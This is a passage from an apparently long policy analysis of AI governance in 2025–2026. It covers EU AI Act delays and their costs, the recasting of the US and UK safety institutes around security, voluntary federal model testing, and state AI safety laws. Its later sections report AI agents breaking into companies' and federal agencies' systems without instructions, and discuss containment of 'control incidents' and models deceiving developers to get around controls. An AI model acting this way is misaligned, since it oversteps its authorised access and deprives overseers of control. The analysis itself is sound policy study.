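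South Korea dealt with a similar lack of readiness by letting its duties begin on time and suspending the fines for at least a year. That keeps pressure on firms to prepare and lets a regulator learn from early cases. This approach works poorly when a product cannot legally be sold without an outside assessor, so the EU would still have needed a delay for some products. For hiring software, suspending fines would probably have met most of the objections with less risk to safety than a delay.

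### What compliance would have cost

The Commission could not say with confidence how much it was saving companies. Its officials admitted that there were no reliable calculations of compliance costs, since most of the Act did not yet apply. They relied on 2021 estimates that a provider of a high-risk system would pay at most about €10,000 if it already followed standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The study behind those estimates found that a firm with no quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

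To estimate how much missing standards would add to companies' costs, the European Commission surveyed companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early and received 44 responses. Of those who answered the question about costs, a fifth expected a rise of more than 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent. Officials calculated an average increase of 34 per cent from these answers.

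That average seems to count the remaining 40 per cent, who gave no figure, as expecting no increase at all. Using the middle of each range and 80 per cent for the highest group gives

0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 ≈ 34.

Among only the companies that gave a figure, the average is about 57 per cent. The percentages are also consistent with just 15 or 30 companies having answered the question, so the result is fragile however it is calculated.

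| Change the Commission proposed | Estimated saving per year |
| --- | --- |
| Delaying the high-risk rules until standards are ready | €68 million to €204 million |
| Ending companies' duty to ensure AI literacy | €223 million |
| Supervising more systems from the AI Office (saves national authorities money) | €3.7 million |
| Lighter documentation for mid-sized firms | €2.5 million |
| Ending registration of exempt systems | €0.15 million |
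| Total | €297 million to €433 million |

More than half of the total savings comes from the literacy duty, which has little to do with standards. Officials assumed the duty cost about 222,750 companies an average of €1,000 a year each. Lawmakers kept part of it, so companies will save less than estimated.

Even the highest total is only about 0.002 per cent of the EU's annual economic output, and about a two-thousandth of the extra investment that Draghi thought Europe needed. These savings can hardly determine whether Europe catches up with the United States in AI, though they may still matter to a start-up with ten employees and no legal department. The estimates also leave out the cost of firms delaying or cancelling products because they are unsure of the law, which could be the largest cost.

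Officials did not estimate the monetary value of the protection that people would lose during the delay. They expected the delay to postpone some of the benefits for fundamental rights and judged this proportionate. The Commission also published no full impact assessment, arguing that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". However, lawmakers adopted a different option when they replaced the Commission's flexible starting date with a fixed one.

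The 2021 estimates put the ordinary costs of the high-risk rules at €200 million to €600 million a year, which firms also avoid while the rules are on hold. With the 34 per cent added for missing standards, the delay saves them roughly €800 million a year at most, or €1.80 for each EU resident. The Commission could have compared this saving with the value of a year of protection from faulty hiring, credit and policing systems, although it is uncertain which is greater.

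### What environmental rules did to competitiveness

For decades, economists have studied how environmental rules affect competitiveness. Some expect strict rules to drive factories to countries with weaker ones. Michael Porter, a business scholar at Harvard, argued in the 1990s that well-designed rules can instead push firms to innovate in ways that more than cover the cost of complying.

The evidence does not clearly support either side. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that stricter environmental rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects were small compared with other influences on where companies produce, such as wages and distance to customers. The rules encouraged cleaner technology, but the gains did not seem large enough to cover the firms' compliance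 costs.

Costs can still be heavy in particular places. Michael Greenstone found that American counties subject to strict air-pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to counties that were not. Some of those jobs moved to the less regulated counties, so the national loss was smaller. A later study found that the EU's emissions trading system cut regulated firms' emissions by about 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012 without harming their economic performance. But carbon permits were cheap for much of that period, and firms received many of them free.

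These findings weaken the claim that safety rules must cause Europe to lose its AI industry, but they concern factories. A pollution rule usually binds only plants inside the country, which gives foreign competitors an advantage. The AI Act instead applies to anyone who sells a covered system in the EU, so an American company must meet the same requirements there as a German one. European firms can still be at a disadvantage if they depend more on European customers, or if a fixed cost that is minor for a large American firm takes up much of a small European firm's budget.

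Research on the EU's data protection law, which has a similarly wide reach, suggests that this is a real risk. One study found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Another found that websites soon used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and that Google gained ground on smaller suppliers. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, so losing them was a benefit. Still, applying the same rule to every firm can favour the largest, which in AI are mostly American. This is a much stronger argument for helping small firms, for example with the shorter documentation form, than for delaying the law for everyone.

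### Sustainability reports and combustion engines

The EU also weakened some of its environmental laws in the same years, which helps to separate the effect of missing standards from that of the competitiveness agenda. A 2022 directive required about 50,000 companies to report publicly on their environmental and social effects. The general standards for these reports were ready in 2023, unlike those for the AI Act, and the largest listed companies published their first reports in 2025.

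The EU scaled back the requirement anyway. In February 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it for companies that had not yet started complying and exempting about 80 per cent of covered companies. Lawmakers approved the postponement within seven weeks. Early in 2026 they limited the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which exempted even more companies than the Commission had proposed. The same law narrowed a separate duty to check suppliers for environmental damage and human rights abuses.

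The Commission expected the reporting changes to save about €4.4 billion a year, roughly ten times the most it claimed for the AI changes, so the economic motive for them was stronger. But the EU loosened the reporting rules for the sake of competitiveness although the standards were ready, so it would probably have loosened the AI Act somewhat even if CEN and CENELEC had met their deadlines. Several of the AI changes, such as those on literacy and machinery, had little to do with standards. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission had failed to justify skipping its usual steps before proposing the cuts to company reporting.

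In 2023 the EU decided that new cars must emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. In December 2025 the Commission proposed requiring a 90 per cent cut in emissions instead, with manufacturers making up the rest through cleaner fuels and low-carbon European steel. This would let them keep selling some cars with combustion engines, but the proposal still needed approval from the Parliament and the Council. Manufacturers had argued that demand for electric cars was growing too slowly and that Chinese competitors were far ahead in making them.

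Delaying a rule can disadvantage companies that prepared for it. In a smaller change to its car rules in 2025, the EU let carmakers meet that year's emissions target as an average over three years, which helped those that were behind. Volvo Cars, which had invested early in electric models, objected that last-minute changes put companies like it at a disadvantage. Companies that were ready for the AI Act can make the same complaint, though they were much less visible in the debate over delaying it than Volvo was in the debate over car rules.

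The EU's farm simplification package follows the same approach. *Progress on simplification*, a Commission factsheet, puts the package's savings at €1.8 billion for farmers and €210 million for public administrations.

So far, the EU has delayed most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements without removing them, while it has exempted the great majority of companies covered by the reporting law from reporting. But it also postponed the reporting duties at first, then cut them less than a year later. The Commission is now reviewing all its digital rules in a "Digital Fitness Check" and said it would propose further adjustments in the second half of its term, which ends in 2029. The high-risk rules for hiring and border control will not yet apply when that half begins.

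## Recasting AI safety as security in the United States and the United Kingdom

Britain and the United States had put most of their AI safety work into two testing institutes that no statute protected. The two governments could therefore change the institutes' names and remits by announcement, whereas the EU had to amend a law to loosen its AI rules. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names and kept them open, although many people had expected the American one to close.

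### How a goal survives under another name

Officials who want to protect a secondary goal can present it as part of something their government already values. National security suits this purpose because every government has agencies, budgets and legal powers for it. The description is often accurate. For example, a model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent endangers both the public and the state. But software that unfairly rejects older job applicants doesn't threaten the state, so an institute devoted to security has little reason to study it.

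Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much of the goal fits the new description. Let p₀ be the chance that an institute survives with its full remit, p₁ the chance that it survives after the change, and s the share of its protective value that it keeps. Changing the description gives more protection on average if

s × p₁ > p₀

If recasting an institute around security raises its chance of survival from 30 to 90 per cent, the change is worthwhile only if the institute keeps more than a third of its value. People who worry mainly about engineered diseases will put this share, s, close to 1, while people who worry mainly about discrimination will put it close to 0. The share can also shrink later, because the officials now in charge of the goal decide which parts of it count as security.

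### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce with £100 million in start-up funding. The institute's founding document listed four subjects for testing: abilities that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks; effects on society, including manipulation, biased outputs and discrimination; the security of the systems themselves; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

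On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Kyle's department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

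Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which was largely true. Its research agenda of May 2025 still covered loss of control and the ways AI systems influence people. That July it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Few security ministries would have funded this, so the institute seems to have defined "security" broadly enough to include what its staff already considered important.

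The institute had a little over 30 technical researchers in the spring of 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by 2025, with a budget of about £66 million a year. That budget can't be compared with the start-up fund to tell whether funding rose or fell, because the fund was not an annual budget. The institute also continued to publish, including a December 2025 report on trends in frontier models.

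The clear loss from the renaming was the institute's work on bias, a small part of what it did. British regulators still enforce laws on discrimination and data protection, but they don't have the institute's access to the most capable models before release. The renaming probably made the rest of the institute's work easier to defend in budget talks, but the institute still depends on developers' consent.

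### The American institute becomes CAISI

President Biden's administration created the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. A separate Biden order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

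In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept the institute and gave it a national security purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the focus on security and asked lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority.

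NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's latest name, describes its current remit. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also looks for hidden access points and covert foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems, a task that suits a government competing with China.

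The centre's remit also includes promotion. It is industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and it must defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help to ensure US dominance of international standards. Although the centre does not regulate companies, its staff face much the same conflict as staff at an agency with a dual mandate. If they find a serious flaw in an American model, publishing it could help a foreign government argue for the kind of regulation the centre is supposed to resist.

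The centre has expanded its testing agreements despite its narrower purpose. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering tests before and after release. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directives. But according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026), the centre had only 20 to 30 full-time employees in June 2026 to examine systems that, as Asia Society notes, cost billions of dollars to train.

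### A director for four days and a pause on reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the centre. Asia Society reports that the White House pushed him out after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The company had fallen out with the Pentagon after refusing to let it use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, and the government had designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science.

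Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for a leading developer. Hiring them creates a conflict of interest, as letting Boeing employees certify Boeing's aircraft did. But the White House apparently objected to Burns because of which developer he had worked for, which tests political loyalty more than independence.

Early in June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing reports on its model evaluations while they put a new executive order into effect. The centre could still test models and share the results within the government. One of the officials who gave the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates computer security policy from the White House. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report.

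In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, then asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd defended publication as a way to compete with China, arguing that open results help American researchers and that the centre had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He did not argue that the public has a right to know how dangerous American models are.

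The pause was not complete. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. An unflattering review of a foreign model serves both security and competitiveness, while an unflattering review of an American model serves security but somewhat harms competitiveness. Reviews of the second kind are therefore better evidence of how officials weigh the two goals. One listing is not enough to show that officials treat reviews of foreign and American models differently.

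### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic had introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding software weaknesses that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* also mentions OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a cause of concern in Washington. The German Marshall Fund adds a political reason for the order. Congressional elections were due in November, nearly twice as many voters viewed AI negatively as positively, and a faction of Trump's supporters led by Steve Bannon wanted the government to vet models.

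An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with a model before release, while the final order allows 30. Trump was due to sign the draft about two weeks earlier but postponed the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. In an annotated edition from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Michelle Nie writes that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, reportedly persuaded Trump to withdraw the draft. Sacks had warned that the rules would slow the race with China.

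The industry objected to the 90-day window because a developer that releases a new version every two months would always have at least one model waiting for the government, and rivals who did not take part could release theirs first. But the shorter window gives testers less time to work out how to get the best performance from a model, which they must do before they can judge its capabilities.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

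1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
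3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities can strengthen their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

Each step is voluntary for developers, and "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so two days would also satisfy the order. The order does not require developers to fix what the testers find. One clause bars the use of this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or approval before release. Under another, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Citizens therefore cannot sue over an ignored finding, whereas the Endangered Species Act allows citizen suits.

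James Sanders of CNAS points out that the test covers only cyber risks, although AI may also help people make biological weapons. The test also applies only to models that a company plans to release, while developers use their strongest models internally for research too. Sanders thinks this could encourage them to keep more models in-house. An internal model can't directly help an outside criminal, but it can still malfunction or be stolen.

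### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to finish the details. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), they met the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Two days later, an official confirmed to reporters that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some members of Congress called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc".

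The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments, according to Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models because American companies let it. If the framework or an agreement under it restricted sharing, the institute could lose access without any decision by the British government. The British and American institutes have worked together before, and NIST lists a joint exercise from when the American centre was still called CAISI.

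### Is voluntary testing a licence?

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Developers can legally release a model without asking permission, so this description depends on what the government can do to a company that refuses. Caleb Withers of CNAS notes that developers will remember the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic when they decide whether to cooperate. The government also buys a great deal of AI. According to Asia Society, the Commerce Department used export-control rules in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that foreign adversaries could get around its safeguards.

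Vivek Chilukuri, also of CNAS, makes the opposite complaint. He thinks it is untenable to let companies choose whether to show the government what amount to cyber weapons. If they can refuse without consequences, national security depends on their goodwill.

One could settle the argument by finding a developer that released a covered model without submitting it for testing and seeing how the government responded. Outsiders can't do this because the threshold is classified. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part when he spoke in August. The available evidence suggests considerable informal pressure, but it comes from other disputes, not from a developer refusing a test.

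If the system does work as a licence, it lacks most of the protections that licences normally offer. A company that applies for a reactor licence can read the standard, get reasons for the decision and challenge it in court. Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, using a secret threshold, and the order provides no appeal.

### The September accord

The government soon had a problem that its test was not designed to detect. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into other companies' systems. By late September, OpenAI's agents had also gained access to data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

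*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework came weeks after the first of these breaches. The framework measures how well a model can hack, but when an agent breaks into a system without instructions, it also matters whether the agent will stay within its task. A model's hacking skill does not determine whether it would pass a test of obedience.

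On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and released an accord with them, which he compared to a constitution. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed it, committing to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that independent auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and that the companies will try to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

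The accord brought part of the loss-of-control issue back into federal policy, but in a weaker form than the June order's test. It is voluntary, and the companies control the audits. A headline in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". At the same event, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly, so the government's competitiveness goal did not change.

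The politics were awkward for the president. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. A voluntary accord let the administration respond without imposing costs on companies whose leaders were involved, some of whom were also donors. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president.

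The White House also issued an executive order on "super intelligence" that day. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the testing centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Specialists normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people at nearly everything, so readers of American documents now have to work out whether a rule concerns such systems or an ordinary chatbot.

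### What the agencies did next

On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published advice on the break-ins. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Its ten recommended practices include checking that monitoring tools work, shutting down unwanted activity, strengthening containment before restarting an agent, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

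The guidance covers incidents during training and testing, before any release, so it applies to models that the June order does not cover. Like the order, it is voluntary, so a company that hides an incident breaks no duty under it, although incident reports are most useful to other developers when every company submits them.

Later publications widened the subject a little further. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, covered harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as deliberate attacks. On 24 November CAISSI asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model.

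CAISSI also helped a private company publish a test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on knowledge that people could use for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI, which builds AI tests, ran about 30 frontier models through the questions. Models were right about half the time, and the best were right about two-thirds of the time. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Whether they answered did not depend on how the likely benefit compared with the risk.

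The public needs this kind of result, and the classified test cannot provide it. Anyone can now ask developers why their models answer questions the developers consider risky.

### Who controls testing in Washington

Several bodies have competed to control model testing throughout 2026. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The table shows what each body contributes and how its position changed.

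| Body | What it brings | Change in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI (Commerce Department) | Testing staff and agreements with developers | Lost its new head, paused most reports, and only advises on the classified test through NIST |
| NSA | Classified knowledge of cyberattacks | Decides which models the June order covers |
| Treasury | Closeness to the president | Jointly leads the June framework and talks with China on AI |
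| National Cyber Director | Coordination of policy on computer security | Helped draft the June order and gained a share in running the centre |
| White House science office | Science policy and AI promotion | Gained a share in running the centre |
| Energy Department | Classified nuclear tests of AI models since 2024 | No named role in the June order |

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his chief coordinator of AI policy and tasked him with maintaining American leadership.

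Moving the officials could give the technical experts more influence, since they would work in the building where decisions are made. It could also weaken the centre they leave, which has 20 to 30 staff and would lose at least a tenth of them with the departure of three senior people. Advice from a White House employee to the president's staff is also much easier to keep private than an agency report.

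Daniel Remler of CNAS could not see why the centre, given its experience, did not at least share the lead on the classified test. Asia Society's explanation, that the centre lacked authority to match its expertise, fits the evidence well. The bodies that gained in 2026 all had access to the president or control over secrets. The centre had neither, and its agreements with developers depended on the secretary above it.

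### Which risks remain

The table compares the stated scope of the three testing arrangements in late 2026. It does not show how well each body carries out its testing.

| Risk | UK institute | CAISSI | Classified test under the June order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI acting outside its instructions | Yes | Voluntary guidance since October 2026 | No |
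| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Yes, emphasised since 2025 | Not in its stated remit | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Not a focus since 2025 | Not in its stated remit | No |

Programs with more authority cover fewer risks. The British institute has the widest scope but cannot compel anyone, while the classified test has the backing of the NSA and the Treasury but covers one risk. Some American states have begun to write their own laws on risks the federal test does not cover.

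Nuclear risk is a partial exception. According to Asia Society, the Energy Department's laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. They also worked with the company on filters that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are adopting the method. Secret testing has therefore produced a safeguard that companies use, which few public safety frameworks have demonstrably done.

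### What security agencies add

One argument for having security agencies test AI models is that they know what hostile governments can already do. A civilian tester can check whether a model finds a known software flaw, but NSA staff can judge whether it gives a hostile government a new ability. They also have legal authority to handle the information needed for that judgment. If the government published the exact level of ability at which it considers a model worrying, it might reveal what American hackers can do and what they fear.

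Keeping questions secret can make tests more reliable. Developers can train models on questions that have circulated widely, so the models score well without having the ability being tested. Scale kept the DualChem questions away from models for this reason. But Sanders at CNAS notes that evaluators often keep questions secret and still publish their methods and results. The June order classifies the whole process, which goes well beyond what a reliable test needs.

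Security agencies also bring authority, but the evidence that a security label brings funding is mixed. Congress and presidents have long funded intelligence generously. Yet CISA, which defends civilian networks and has a leading role in the order, had 2,200 staff in June 2026, down from 3,400, and the president's 2027 budget proposed cutting its funding by a further $707 million. The testing centre stayed very small, although the administration described its work as a matter of national security. Britain's institute kept its funding and grew, but ministers had been willing to fund it under its old name too.

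### What secrecy and narrow scope cost

Under the order, the NSA sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the testing standards independently. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order does not specify who should get it.

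The NSA has its own conflict because it both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. When a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency has a reason to get it fixed and a reason to keep it secret and exploit it. The order partly addresses this by creating a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. But outsiders can't tell how often the agency chooses repair over secrecy, just as they couldn't tell how the Atomic Energy Commission settled its internal disputes.

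Secrecy may hurt competitiveness as well as safety. Remler warns that putting an intelligence agency at the centre may deter allies who are considering American technology. A French or Japanese buyer can read a NIST report and check its method, but has to take the NSA's findings on trust.

Recasting AI safety as security has had quite different results for the British and American institutes. The British institute has remained a technical body that publishes research and studies loss of control. In the United States, the security framing first justified the centre's existence and then justified other agencies taking over its most important work. Security is the main purpose of the NSA and of Cairncross's office, so once testing counted as security, they had a better claim to it than a standards agency did.

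### The parallel with environmental aims

The history of the two institutes resembles the environmental cases, where advocates often succeeded by linking their aim to a sector's own objectives. It also supports Lafferty's warning that shared benefits can hide losses. The president issued an order on cyber risk within two months of Mythos, but both governments dropped bias from their testing without a public debate about whether it mattered less.

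A farming ministry that protects birds because they help farmers will stop when the birds become a nuisance, since its purpose is to serve farmers. Security agencies don't exist to help AI companies and can have their own reasons to impose burdens on them. The NSA, for example, wants to see every model, which the industry would not have chosen. A safety goal has a better chance in a conflict with growth if it is tied to a powerful aim other than growth.

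Even so, growth prevailed where the two conflicted in 2026. The 90-day period became 30 days, and the order ruled out mandatory approval. This is at most coordination on the scale from coordination to prioritisation, because officials may look for dangers but may not delay a release over them.

After AI agents broke into real systems, loss of control partly returned to the American agenda, described in computer security terms such as "incidents" and "containment". Other risks can return the same way if they cause a breach that security officials recognise as their responsibility, but a model that gives some patients worse medical advice than others would not cause such a breach.

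## State laws when the national government favours promotion

While the federal government was setting up voluntary tests, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that bind the largest AI developers. A state can do this because it has its own voters, its own legislature and an attorney general who can sue. Its laws can also help people in other states, because developers usually release the same model across the country. If one state makes them publish how they test it, users in the other 49 can read that too.

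Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. American state governments have no vote in Congress, unlike German state governments, which can block some national laws through their seats in the upper house, as they did with solar payments.

Suppose, as an invented example, that three states each have a safety law with a 50 per cent chance of lasting five years. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one law survives is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. If there is also a 40 per cent chance that Congress overrides all three, the probability falls to about 53 per cent. Both estimates are too high, because the same companies lobby in every state capital and the laws' chances are therefore not independent.

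### California's veto

States also compete for the AI industry, and California has the most to lose. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. A new state board would have overseen the rules.

*Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal rules would serve American competitiveness better than "a patchwork of state laws" and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work.

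Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also cited the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. About eight months later, the Commerce Department renamed the institute and narrowed its purpose, which reduced a federal safeguard to which California had partly deferred.

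Wiener replied in a statement from his office that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". But Newsom had written that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He asked a group of experts for a policy framework, and exactly a year after the veto he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch" in an analysis.

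Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only very large models, which is also true of SB 53. He probably cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models they covered.

### What the three laws require

The table draws on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

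| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; register and pay fees | All the duties in the other two columns |
| Who has the full duties | Developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
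| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens lives | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it threatens lives | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it threatens lives |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
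| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework |

Under all three laws, developers write their own safety frameworks. A framework must explain how the developer judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what the developer does about that danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own rules. None of the laws sets a minimum level of safety, so a cautious company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

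The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of revenue.

The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Developers have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 would probably have fallen outside the definition unless they had also deceived their developers. According to San Francisco Public Press, California lawmakers narrowed the definition in the weeks before they passed SB 53, and New York then copied the change.

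Even SB 53 is partly promotional. It creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller firms, and its first legislative finding is that California leads the world in AI.

Illinois went furthest on verification. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has some of the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who certified the company's aircraft.

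### How New York's bill changed before signature

New York's legislature passed a much stronger RAISE Act in June 2025. Industry groups such as NetChoice, which had failed to stop the bill in the legislature, then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). New York governors can sign a bill on condition that lawmakers pass a second one changing it, a practice known as "chapter amendments". In December Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with one nearly identical to California's law.

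AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) contains the version that the legislature passed, and the table compares it with the final law.

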